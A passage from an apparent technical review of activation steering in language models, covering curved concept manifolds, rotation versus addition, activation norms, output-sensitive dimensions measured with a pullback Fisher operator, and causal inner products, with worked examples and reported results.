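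The same step doesn't work from other days. Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78), and adding (−1.90, 0.43) should give Friday, but the result is (−1.28, 1.22), which lies well outside the circle and is closest in direction to Thursday. A rotation by 154.3° does take every day to the one three days later. The seven "three days later" vectors add up to zero, so a difference-in-means vector for this relation would be zero even though the model represents the relation perfectly.

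The circle spans two dimensions, but a single number, the angle, gives the position on it. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which concerns image generators, writes steering along a curve in a general form:

h + γ(z + α) − γ(z)

Here z is the activation's position along the curve and γ(z) is the point at that position. If the curve is a straight line, γ(z) = c + zw, then the added vector is αw wherever the activation starts. This is ordinary additive steering. On any other curve, the vector to add depends on the starting point.

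### Moving through the days in order

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested this view on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions about days, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They recorded activations at layer 28, reduced them to 64 dimensions with principal component analysis, and averaged the activations from questions with the same correct answer. They then fitted a spline, a smooth curve, through the averages.

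The spline s converts a position u into an activation. To move from h₀ to h₁, at positions u₀ and u₁, the researchers replaced the model's activation with 50 points along one of two paths:

straight: (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

curved: s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

where t rises from 0 to 1. On the curved path, the most likely answer moved through neighbouring days in order. On the straight path, it jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and near the middle unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any day.

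To measure this, they fitted a second curve through the model's normal output probabilities and computed how far the steered outputs were from it. The distance between two sets of probabilities p and q was −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is 0 if p and q are identical. The table gives the total distance along each path.

| Task | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
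| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the straight path strayed 2.8 times as far as the curved one. But the curved path has a built-in advantage, since it passes close to the average activations for the days in between, where the model would naturally name those days. A second experiment avoids this problem by starting from a natural sequence of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, months and letters, the fitted curve accounted for 75–78% of the variation in the activations found, while a straight path accounted for 23–42%. For ages, the figures were 47% and 24%.

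The method also works in two dimensions. When the model was given random walks on a 5 × 5 grid of arbitrary words, its activations for those words formed a curved sheet. Steering along one coordinate of the sheet moved the model's predictions up or down the grid without moving them sideways.

A spline requires labelled activations and a known order. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, instead trained a network to learn distances between activations from differences in the model's outputs, and steered along the shortest paths under those distances. On the same benchmark, their paths were more natural than the baselines for weekdays and months but less natural for letters and ages. The results aren't directly comparable, as they acknowledge, because they replaced the whole activation while the spline and the straight path changed only 64 dimensions. They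 claim only that a useful approximation to a smooth curve can be learned, without claiming that such a curve exists in the model.

Steering along a straight line can also distort a numerical prediction. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) took a model whose predictions followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 and steered the mean from 300 towards 700. On the straight path, the predictions were much more spread out by the time their mean reached 500, while following the curve kept the standard deviation close to 100. For comparison, an equal mixture of the distributions at 300 and 700 also has a mean of 500, but its standard deviation is 224.

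### Curves for attitudes and personas

Most behaviours lack the obvious order that days and numbers have. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for curves without relying on such an order. They used polynomial kernel principal component analysis, which in effect adds products of two or three coordinates to each activation before finding straight axes. This makes some curves straight. For example, the circle x² + y² = 1 becomes a straight line when plotted with x² and y² as the axes.

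They mapped the activations that show a behaviour and those that don't into this new space and took the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, as the steering direction ẑ. If φ is the map into the space, the steered activation is

φ⁻¹(φ(h) + αẑ) + [h − φ⁻¹(φ(h))]

The map has no exact inverse, so φ⁻¹ is an approximation, and the term in brackets restores what the activation loses when it is mapped to the new space and back. A straight push in the new space follows a curve in the original one.

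The researchers compared this method with a difference-in-means vector on two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. The first four rows give the percentage-point increase in the probability of choosing the matching answer to multiple-choice questions. The last four give the increase in a judge's trait score (out of 100) for open-ended responses.

| Behaviour | Llama, curved | Llama, straight | Phi, curved | Phi, straight |
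|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

The curved method did better than the straight vector in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons. On open-ended responses, it did better in three, worse in four and the same in one, and its average gain in Llama was 28 points, compared with 49 for the straight vector. Straight steering's very small effects on Phi's multiple-choice answers are also suspicious, because straight vectors raised the same model's trait scores by 61 to 90 points. Raval and colleagues used one layer per model for all behaviours, and Robertson and colleagues found that fixing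 the layer in advance can make a good direction look ineffective.

On artificial data on spheres, the two methods performed similarly at low curvature, but straight steering got worse at high curvature. Raval and colleagues raised the curvature by shrinking the sphere, so a step of the same length also covered more of it. The result therefore reflects step length relative to the radius, not curvature alone.

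Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) studied blends of two personas in *PersonaManifold*. They gave about 2,000 character descriptions to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, averaged each model's activations for each character over 40 questions, and subtracted its activations without a persona. They then linked each persona to its nearest neighbours, found the shortest route between two personas through this network, smoothed the route and moved along it.

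They tested the method separately on the pairs whose curved path differed most from a straight line and the pairs whose path differed least. In the first group, responses at intermediate points were more consistent with one another on the curved path. Their average similarity in Llama was 0.72 on the curved path and 0.58 on the straight one, and the gaps in the other two models were 0.13 and 0.14. In the second group, the two methods performed about equally well. Human raters also found the curved blends somewhat more natural, rating them 3.82 out of 5, compared with 3.41 for the straight ones.

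Each point on the curve is a steering vector, which Xu and colleagues scaled and added to the activation as usual. The curve determines which vector to add for a given blend of personas, so the experiment doesn't show that bringing out a single persona requires curved steering.

### How addition changes angle and length

Another objection to adding vectors is that one number, α, controls two changes at once. Let r be the length of an activation h, and c its cosine with the unit steering vector v̂. Then

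h = r(c v̂ + √(1 − c²) w)

where w is a unit vector perpendicular to v̂. Adding αv̂ gives

new length = √(r² + 2αrc + α²)

new cosine = (rc + α) / new length

In the worked example from the first section, h = (3, 1, 1) has length 3.32 and makes an angle of 25° with v̂. Adding 1.5v̂ gives (4, 1.5, 2), which has length 4.72 and makes an angle of 17°. The push turned the activation 8° towards v̂ and made it 42% longer.

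Adding the same vector also turns different tokens' activations by different angles. If two activations are perpendicular to v̂ and have lengths 10 and 20, adding 10v̂ turns the first by 45° and the second by 27°.

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, argue that the angle is what matters. Many current models use a form of normalisation that divides an activation by a measure of its length before each attention and MLP step, so those steps receive its direction and not its length. They therefore rotate the activation within a fixed plane. One axis of the plane, b₁, is a difference-in-means direction. The other, b₂, comes from the main way in which such directions vary across layers, after making it perpendicular to b₁. If p is the part of h that lies in the plane, the steered activation is

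h − p + ‖p‖(cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂)

This leaves each activation's length unchanged and puts every activation at the same angle θ within the plane. Because it sets a fixed angle, it is more like ablation, which sets a component to a fixed value, than addition, which shifts the component.

If the length is held fixed, the two older methods become rotations in the plane that contains h and v̂. Ablation turns the activation until it is perpendicular to v̂, and addition turns it towards v̂. *ORBIT* (2026) describes addition as approximately the small-angle case of rotation. Addition turns an activation that starts perpendicular to v̂ by arctan(α/r). Doubling α from 0.2r to 0.4r almost doubles the angle, from 11° to 22°, but doubling α from 2r to 4r increases it only from 63° to 76°.

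Rotation still requires a good direction. Vu and Nguyen tested their method mainly on refusal, and rotating in a random plane had little or no effect in five of six models. Rotation also doesn't necessarily follow a concept's curve. It does in the weekday example only because that circle lies in the plane of rotation and is centred at the origin.

### Whether activations lie on a sphere

Methods that preserve length make the most sense if angles represent concepts and changing the length does harm. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested both assumptions on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

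In the middle layers of Llama and Qwen models, the standard deviation of activation length was typically about 10–15% of the average. In Gemma 2 9B, it was 53% at the last token of the prompt, three quarters of the way through the network. For comparison, it would be only about 1% for a vector of 4,096 independent, normally distributed coordinates with equal variance. The activations therefore don't lie close to one sphere, though a rotation can still preserve the length of each token's activation.

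Next, they trained linear classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from the whole activation, from its direction alone or from its length alone. On one sentiment dataset, accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 92.5% with the whole activation, 92.4% with direction and 53.4% with length, where guessing would give about 50%. The pattern held across models and datasets, including in Gemma, where length varies enough that it could have carried information. These concepts can therefore be read from direction alone, although a classifier can't show what happens when length changes.

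To find out, Aparin and Gaintseva steered activations to the same cosine γ with v̂ in two ways. One was a rotation that kept the length at r. The other was addition, with a different α for each token:

α = r(γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c)

Addition leaves the part of the activation perpendicular to v̂ unchanged, while rotation shrinks it to keep the activation's total length the same. If an activation starts perpendicular to v̂, reaching γ = 0.7 by addition makes it 40% longer. Reaching the same angle by rotation shrinks the perpendicular part to 71% of its original size.

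At high γ, rotation did much more damage, with a larger rise in perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text) and a larger loss of accuracy on general-knowledge questions. Making the rotated activation 20% longer at γ = 0.7 reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. Across the lengths tested, from 10% shorter to 20% longer, the effect on the target behaviour varied by at most about 2.5 percentage points. The 20% increase worked best at γ = 0.7, so an even larger increase may work better.

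The researchers suggest that a longer activation has more capacity for the rest of the context. But lengthening it multiplies everything in it by the same factor, and the next normalisation removes that factor. A simpler explanation may be that the next layer adds the same output to a longer vector and so turns it less. Length also isn't the only thing that affects stability. When the researchers used one fixed α for all tokens, restoring the original lengths afterwards made little difference, while rotating every token by the same angle raised perplexity sharply at high strengths.

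### When a straight step is enough

A short straight step stays close to a curve. On a weekday circle of radius 1, the midpoint of a straight one-day step is 0.90 from the centre, compared with 0.62 for two days and 0.22 for three. For a short step of length L on a curve of radius R, the largest gap between the step and the curve is about L²/(8R), so halving the step reduces the gap to a quarter. This fits the results of Xu and colleagues, whose curved paths had little advantage where the route was nearly straight.

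The shape of the path also matters less when only its end counts. In the weekday experiment, the straight and curved paths started and finished at the same activations, so a researcher who wants the model to say "Thursday" instead of "Monday" can take either. Many of the behaviours that people steer are closer to this case. For example, safety refusal needed only one dimension in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Five straight dimensions weren't enough for the other kind of refusal they studied, but they didn't test whether a curve would do better.

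*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* covers 24 families of yes-or-no concepts. Difference-in-means vectors worked where the model's output layer could read the concept linearly, and failed where the concept was present but only a non-linear classifier could detect it. In some models, they began to work in late layers, where the concept had become linearly readable. When a vector fails, a researcher might therefore try a later layer before fitting a curve. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) links failure to inconsistent activation differences, which could result from either curvature or noise.

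The clearest evidence that steering needs a curve comes from ordered quantities whose intermediate values matter, such as weekdays, months, letters, ages, positions on a learned grid and the mean of a numerical prediction. Curves also help with blending some personas. For attitudes such as power-seeking, a curve has given larger effects in two small models, but a straight vector might still match them. Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal, sycophancy and persuasion as untested. Their method compares steered outputs with a known sequence of natural outputs, and it is less clear what that sequence would be for a model that gradually becomes more sycophantic.

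## How many directions the model's output responds to

Cones, code vectors and curves all concern the control of one behaviour. Researchers can also ask how many directions affect a model's predictions on any behaviour. If only a few dozen out of several thousand do, pushing activations in most directions has little effect, and two vectors that look unrelated can have similar effects because they share a small component in those few dozen directions.

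The number of directions the output responds to is a different quantity from the number of dimensions in which activations vary. Even when the two numbers are equal, the directions can differ. Suppose an activation has three coordinates. Across prompts, the first ranges from −10 to 10, the second ranges from −1 to 1, and the third is always 0. If the logits depend only on the second and third coordinates, both numbers are two, but only the second coordinate both varies and affects the output. Principal component analysis would rank the first coordinate highest, although changing it does not affect the logits, and would miss the third, which a steering vector could use to change them.

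Recorded activations are enough to measure how much the activations vary, but measuring how sensitive the output is to them requires changing the activations or calculating how the output would respond if they changed.

### Three ways to count dimensions

Most counts start from a spectrum, a list of numbers that gives the size of something along each of several perpendicular directions. For variation, these are the singular values σ of a matrix whose rows are activations. If the researcher first subtracts the average activation, the squares λ = σ² are proportional to the variance along each principal component. Two common summaries are

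participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

effective rank = exp(−Σ p log p), where p = σ / Σσ

The second is the entropy-based effective rank, which differs from the threshold that Pan and colleagues call by the same name. Both formulas give k when k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, but they can disagree when the values are unequal. For the singular values 3, 1, 1 and 1, the squares add up to 12 and the fourth powers add up to 84, so the participation ratio is 144/84, or about 1.7. The values of p are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, so the effective rank is √12, or about 3.5. About two thirds of the gap arises because one formula squares the singular values and the other doesn't. The stable rank of the same spectrum is 12/9, or about 1.3, and it takes three directions to reach 90% of the variance. Counts from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

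The third measure, TwoNN (for "two nearest neighbours"), doesn't use a spectrum. For each of n points, it takes the distance to the second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to the nearest, written μ, and estimates the dimension as

n / Σ log μ

The second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first on a line, but only 7% farther in ten dimensions, because there is much more room at slightly larger distances. TwoNN measures the local, or intrinsic, dimension, which can be lower than the number of straight axes the points span. For example, points packed densely along a circle have a participation ratio of 2 but an intrinsic dimension of 1.

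### One component or two thousand

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, recorded activations at words in English sentences and counted the principal components needed to account for a given share of the variance. The table gives some of their results.

| Model | Width d | 50% of variance, middle layer | 90%, first layer | 90%, middle layer | 90%, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
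| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1 | 838 | 1 | 914 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 1 | 1,952 | 1 | 1,925 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1,536 | 1 | 835 | 1 | 452 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 8 | 1,129 | 794 | 611 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 240 | 1,722 | 2,051 | 1,119 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4,096 | 310 | 1,772 | 2,279 | 1,550 |

In the middle layers of the first three models, a single component accounts for at least 90% of the variance, whereas in Llama and OLMo, half the variance takes hundreds of components. This difference coincides with the presence of outlier activations, which are very large values in a few coordinates. The largest value in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B was about 8,000, while in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters it stayed around 30 to 40.

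Outliers lower these counts without removing any of the other variation. For example, 100 mutually perpendicular activations of length 1 have singular values that are all 1, so the participation ratio and the effective rank are both 100. If one activation becomes 100 times as long and the other 99 stay the same, the participation ratio falls to 1.02 and the effective rank to about 20. The participation ratio falls further because it squares the singular values, which gives the outlier more weight.

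Li and Subramani's own classifiers show that the middle layers still encode information along many dimensions. In Pythia 6.9B, a linear classifier at half depth identified a word's base form (such as "walk" for "walked") with 86.5% accuracy in a dataset with 7,848 base forms, which it could not have done along one axis. This shows only that the information is present, since a classifier can use dimensions that don't affect the model's output.

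The outliers usually belong to the first token of a text. In all six models shown in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), the length of that token's activation rose in the same layers where the entropy of the spectrum dropped. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) attributes the single dominant singular value to one token's great length, as in the example above. It also cites earlier work in which the outliers appear early, stay roughly constant and shrink in the last few layers. That shrinking would explain why the counts in the table recover by the last layer. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the first token's activation grows abruptly at one particular layer and becomes nearly the same for every input.

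Results can therefore depend on which tokens a researcher records. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, one coordinate averages 2,048 on the marker that opens the text, 324 on the first word, and at most 147 on any other token (Roh, Cho and Kim, 2026, *Embracing Anisotropy*). Li and Subramani recorded only words, so this marker doesn't enter their counts. The gap between Gemma and Qwen in the table may partly reflect whether each model's outliers fall on a marker or on a word.

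Steering can also work in layers where variance is concentrated. Li and Subramani report in their abstract that steering was weaker in strongly compressed layers, but in their detailed results most models responded well at every depth. The one marked exception was DeBERTa-v3-Large, which has no strongly compressed layer. They scored steering by whether it changed a classifier's prediction on the activation, not by its effect on the model's output.

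### Local and global dimension can move in opposite directions

In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) used all three measures on seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Their prompts described situations on time scales from one day to 500 years. They report that local dimension falls with depth in five of the seven models, while effective rank rises.

In Pythia 12B, for example, the average TwoNN dimension for prompts with short time scales fell from 15.1 in the first third of the network to 9.9 in the last third. The dimension fell clearly in four models and only slightly in a fifth, Qwen3 14B, from 11.7 to 11.2. It rose slightly in the other two.

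The two trends are compatible because a set of points can have few dimensions locally and still span many overall. Ten thin rods pointing in ten perpendicular directions, for example, are each roughly one-dimensional, but together they span ten dimensions. Deeper layers may likewise sort activations into groups that each have few dimensions but lie in different directions. The prompts all concern time, so prompts about other subjects could give different trends.

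In the middle layers of most of the models, the participation ratio fell close to 1, but the TwoNN dimension was around 10 to 14. If the points lay along a line, the TwoNN dimension would also be about 1. So the points vary in other directions too, and the participation ratio is low because one direction dominates, as with the outliers.

Gupta and Shenk also found that where a model represents information can differ from where it uses it. They ranked attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention in each layer, by how well a classifier could read the time scale from each head, and separately by how much the result changed when they replaced the head's output. With explicitly stated time scales, the two top-ten lists shared no heads in six of the seven models. Counting the dimensions that carry information is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what affects the output.

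### Deriving the sensitivity of the output

Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, measure sensitivity directly. Suppose a researcher adds a small vector δ to an activation. The logits then change by approximately

u = Jδ

where J is the Jacobian from the null-space argument of Venkatesh and Kurapath. A change in the logits doesn't always change the prediction, however. Adding 5 to every logit leaves all the probabilities as they were, and raising the logit of an extremely unlikely token hardly matters.

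The next step is to convert u into a change in probabilities. If token i had probability pᵢ, the softmax function now gives it

pᵢ′ = pᵢ exp(uᵢ) / Σ pⱼ exp(uⱼ)

A standard measure of the difference between two predictions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/pᵢ′), which is 0 when they are identical and positive otherwise. Inserting the formula for pᵢ′ gives

KL = log Σ pⱼ exp(uⱼ) − Σ pᵢuᵢ

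and for small u this is approximately

KL ≈ ½ [Σ pᵢuᵢ² − (Σ pᵢuᵢ)²]

The expression in brackets is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. It is 0 if every logit changes by the same amount, as it should be. In matrix form it is uᵀFu, where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the Fisher matrix of the prediction and the superscript T swaps rows and columns. Replacing u with Jδ gives

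KL ≈ ½ δᵀJᵀFJδ = ½ δᵀKδ, with K = JᵀFJ

F measures differences between predictions, and the pullback Fisher operator K expresses those differences in terms of changes to the activations. K has perpendicular eigenvectors. A small push of length ε along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ changes the prediction by about ½λε², so directions with large eigenvalues are output-sensitive.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates and the vocabulary has two tokens, each with probability 0.5. The first token's logit is twice the first coordinate, and the second token's logit is fixed. K then has an eigenvalue of 1 for the first coordinate and 0 for the second. A push of 0.2 along the first coordinate should give a KL divergence of ½ × 1 × 0.04 = 0.02, and the exact value is 0.0199. If one token had probability 0.99 instead, J would be the same but the eigenvalue would fall from 1 to 0.04, because the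 output is less sensitive to changes in the logits when one token has most of the probability.

The example also shows why K can have few large eigenvalues at any single token. If only k tokens have any probability, F has rank k − 1, and K can't have a higher rank than F. With two possible continuations, only one direction can affect the choice between them, however wide the residual stream is. Real models give every token some probability, so this limit is only approximate, but K should still have few large eigenvalues when a prompt has few plausible continuations.

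### Sensitive directions are few at any one token

Mudarisov and colleagues let δ cover the activations of all tokens up to the one being predicted, which makes K far too large to store. They compute the product of K and a vector without building K, by multiplying the vector by J, F and Jᵀ in turn. The participation ratio requires only the sum of K's eigenvalues and the sum of their squares, which they get using random vectors ξ in which each entry is 1 or −1. The average of ξᵀKξ is the sum of the eigenvalues, and the average of ‖Kξ‖² is the sum of their squares.

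The experiments covered ten open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, run on ordinary text. At each layer, random changes of equal length were made inside the subspace spanned by the leading eigenvectors of K and perpendicular to it. Changes inside the subspace altered the prediction by orders of magnitude more at almost every layer, and the gap usually widened towards the output. The participation ratio of K rose gradually with depth but stayed far below the width of the residual stream.

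The comparison is partly circular because the researchers chose the sensitive directions for their large calculated effect. It still shows that the calculation works for real changes of finite size and that the differences between directions are very large. In a separate test, the predicted ½δᵀKδ agreed well with the observed change in the model's own prediction when δ was moderate in size, which supports the approximation. When δ was very small, the observed change was hard to distinguish from numerical noise.

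K doesn't measure whether a push makes a prediction better or worse. When Mudarisov and colleagues measured the error in predicting the actual next word, a linear term explained most of the change in error and K explained little more. K is also the same for δ and −δ, although opposite steering vectors usually have opposite effects on behaviour.

Even when the participation ratio is low, the large pushes common in steering experiments can steer the model along the remaining directions. If K has one eigenvalue of 1,000 and 999 eigenvalues of 1, its participation ratio is about 4. But the effect grows with the square of the push's length, so a push along any of the 999 weak directions would match a push along the strong one if it were about 32 times as long. By the same rule, the extra length of Jacob G-W's later code vectors would make up for an eightfold difference in sensitivity, although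 pushes of that size may be outside the range where the rule holds.

### A narrow region around the prediction

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) reports that in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, the region near the prediction had fewer than 20 effective dimensions on prompts that call for a one-token answer. The number was about the same in wider models.

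Guda starts with the prediction direction, the vector that the output layer uses to score the model's most likely next token. He removes each activation's component along it and finds the directions in which the remainders vary most across prompts. He then removes the components along those directions and finds the next group in the same way. The region consists of the prediction direction and these two groups, and its effective dimension is 1 plus the two groups' participation ratios.

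This count measures variation, unlike the count from K, because after the first step the procedure selects directions by their variance, whether or not they affect the next token. The number also depends on the prompts. Guda says that it reflects how much a set of prompts requires the model to distinguish, and one-word questions require little. His result and the low participation ratio of K both suggest few directions, but they measure different quantities, so they don't confirm each other.

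His interventions show more directly what the groups do. Disrupting the first group changed the output at once and often made the model treat the prompt as a different kind of task. Disrupting the second changed the output only several tokens later, and the model still treated the prompt as the same kind of task. The thousands of dimensions outside the region are only weakly aligned with the next token, so they contribute little to it directly. Disrupting them also harmed generation, however, so the model needs them to compute what it will write.

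### Why random vectors make weak controls

Many steering experiments compare a vector with random ones of the same length. If K has only a few large eigenvalues, most of a random vector's length is in directions that barely affect the output. With d = 4,096 and 20 sensitive directions, on average 0.5% of a random vector's squared length lies in the sensitive subspace.

A stricter comparison uses vectors that vary as the model's own activations do. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much they vary in each direction, and let tr stand for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If both kinds of vector have an average squared length of ε², the average of δᵀKδ is

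uniformly random: ε² tr(K) / d

drawn from the covariance: ε² tr(KΣ) / tr(Σ)

Suppose K has eigenvalue 1 in 10 of 100 directions and 0 in the other 90. The first formula gives 0.1ε². If 90% of the activations' variance lies in those 10 directions, the second gives 0.9ε², nine times as much.

We should expect some overlap of this kind because a vector drawn from the covariance resembles the difference between two real activations, and such differences often lead to different next words. Training has adapted the later layers to respond to these differences, while a random vector mostly changes combinations of coordinates that rarely change together.

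The high-variance directions aren't guaranteed to overlap with the sensitive ones. If the activations had only 2% of their variance in the 10 sensitive directions, a vector drawn from their covariance would have a fifth as much effect as a random one. Guda found that the prediction direction is nearly perpendicular to the main axes of variance, and Cai and colleagues' trained steering vectors also lay mostly outside those axes. If one outlier dominates the covariance, nearly all the vectors drawn from it will point along that outlier.

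Roh and colleagues set single coordinates to zero at every layer and tested the models on multiple-choice questions. In Qwen3 8B, removing the most important coordinate for each subject cut average accuracy from 73.3% to 22.0%, while removing the hundredth most important cut it by only 1.3 points. The most important coordinates were largely the same as those with large values. Setting a very large value to zero moves the residual stream a very long way, so the experiment doesn't show that the output is unusually sensitive to these coordinates per unit of distance.

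A steering vector might therefore outperform random vectors only because it lies where the output is sensitive, not because it represents the behaviour. Vectors drawn from the covariance would help separate these explanations if researchers first excluded the outliers. Another useful control would be a random vector in the sensitive subspace, scaled to match the steering vector's value of δᵀKδ.

### From one next token to a whole response

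K describes one prediction after one text. Like J, it changes with the text, so the output can respond to few directions for each text but many across all texts. If three texts each have one sensitive direction and the three directions are perpendicular, the participation ratio is 1 for each text but 3 for the average of their K matrices. Mudarisov and colleagues do average over texts, but the runs for which they report computing requirements used only 32 texts per model. So few texts could miss directions that matter for other subjects.

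The size of a change in next-token probabilities is also an unreliable measure of how much behaviour changes. If the probabilities of "Sure" and "Certainly" go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, the KL divergence is 1.76, but the answer that follows may be the same. If the probability of a first word that leads to a refusal rises from 0.1% to 1%, the divergence is only about 0.007, although refusals may become ten times as common. K would also miss the delayed effects that Guda observed, because it covers only the next token.

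The same mathematics can cover whole responses. Suppose a researcher adds a steering vector v at every token. The KL divergence between steered and unsteered responses is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the responses that the unsteered model would write. For a small v, it is about ½ vᵀK_resp v, where

K_resp = average over prompts and responses of Σ JₜᵀFₜJₜ

The sum runs over the tokens t of the response, Fₜ is the Fisher matrix at token t, and Jₜ gives the change in the logits at t when v is present at every token so far. The summed matrix has only d rows and columns, and researchers could estimate its participation ratio with the same random vectors. This would give the number of directions that the model's responses are sensitive to, including directions whose effects appear late. Researchers could also use the matrix to measure the angle between two steering vectors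 by their effects.

To count directions for one behaviour, researchers would replace the KL divergence with a judge's score. For each prompt, they would estimate the gradient of the average score with respect to v, then compute the participation ratio of the gradients across many prompts. If refusal scores rose fastest along the same direction for every prompt, the result would be 1. Both counts describe small perturbations, so researchers would then test them at the strengths people use for steering. They would add vectors of equal length drawn from the sensitive subspace, from its orthogonal complement and from the activations' covariance, and score the complete responses.

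## Whether directions at different angles have different effects

Researchers often decide whether two steering vectors are distinct by looking at the angle between them. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so by this standard they have nothing in common. But suppose the output is 100 times as sensitive to the first coordinate as to the second, so that the operator K from the previous section has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. We can then measure the angle by effect, replacing the inner product u · v with uᵀKv:

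effect cosine = uᵀKv / √(uᵀKu × vᵀKv)

The effect cosine of these two vectors is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1) = 99/101, or about 0.98, because both raise the first coordinate by 1 and their changes to the second hardly affect the output. Vectors separated by a small angle can also have very different effects. For example, (1, 10) and (−1, 10) are 11° apart, but their effect cosine is 0.

The cosine between two directions depends on the choice of inner product, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that the linear representation hypothesis doesn't supply one. Inside an attention head, for example, one can stretch the query vectors along one direction and shrink the key vectors along it to compensate. The model's outputs stay the same but the angles change, so angles there are weak evidence of what the model computes. This change doesn't affect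 the residual stream, so angles there might be meaningful, but researchers still need a reason to trust the ordinary inner product.

### An inner product based on concepts

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposed choosing the inner product by meaning. The paper considers only the model's last step, which gives each word a probability proportional to exp(h · g), where h is the final activation and g is the word's vector. Multiplying every g by an invertible matrix, and h by the inverse of that matrix's transpose, leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Since training depends only on the probabilities, it can't single out one inner product.

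They define a concept by pairs of outputs that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen". Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary without the other. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not. A causal inner product is one that makes separable concepts perpendicular. If a and b are the directions of two concepts among the word vectors, and C is the covariance matrix of those vectors over the vocabulary, the version they use is

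⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀC⁻¹b

Suppose C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, gender has the direction a = (2, 1), and language has the direction b = (2, −1). The ordinary cosine between a and b is 3/5, but their causal inner product is 4/4 − 1/1 = 0. Adding a to the activation raises the logit of "queen" relative to "king" by a · a = 5, but also raises the logits of French words relative to English ones by a · b = 3. Under the theory, the vector to add is instead C⁻¹a = (0.5, 1), which raises "queen" relative to "king" by 2 and leaves French relative to English unchanged.

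The formula assumes that a causal inner product exists and that the model has d mutually separable concepts whose directions span the space. It also assumes that separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, so a rare word counts as much as a common one. These assumptions still leave d numbers free, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 without a principle for doing so. They also say that they don't address intermediate layers, where most steering takes place.

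Tests of 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model found a consistent direction for all but one. Most pairs of directions were nearly perpendicular under the new inner product, but some related concepts, such as different verb forms, were exceptions. After the words "Long live the", adding the gender vector made "queen" the most likely continuation. In a separate measurement, the vector did not change the relative probabilities of "king" and "King".

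Near-perpendicularity is weak evidence for the theory, though. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that similar results for categories and hierarchies of concepts are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. Yao and colleagues cite a related objection, that rescaling by the covariance can make directions nearly perpendicular. The same caution applies to *When Language Representations Interact*, which found 28 contrasts between languages largely separable under this inner product. Pairs that aren't nearly perpendicular are more informative, because chance alone wouldn't concentrate them among related concepts.

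The causal inner product is closely related to K. For steering vectors u and v, rather than word vectors, it is uᵀCv, where C is the covariance matrix of the word vectors with every word weighted equally. At the last layer, leaving out the normalisation, K is the same matrix except that each word is weighted by its current probability, so unlike C it depends on the context.

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, now argue that the geometry should depend on the model's output distribution, and that no single flat geometry is enough. They start with a linear probe (a detector that computes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates) and look for the activation that reaches a chosen probe reading with the smallest KL change in the prediction. For a small step, their method adds K⁻¹w instead of w, where w holds the probe's weights. In one Gemma example,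 the aim was to turn verbs such as "maintain" into "maintains". Adding w also made unrelated words such as "to" more likely along the way, while their method moved probability directly between the two forms.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

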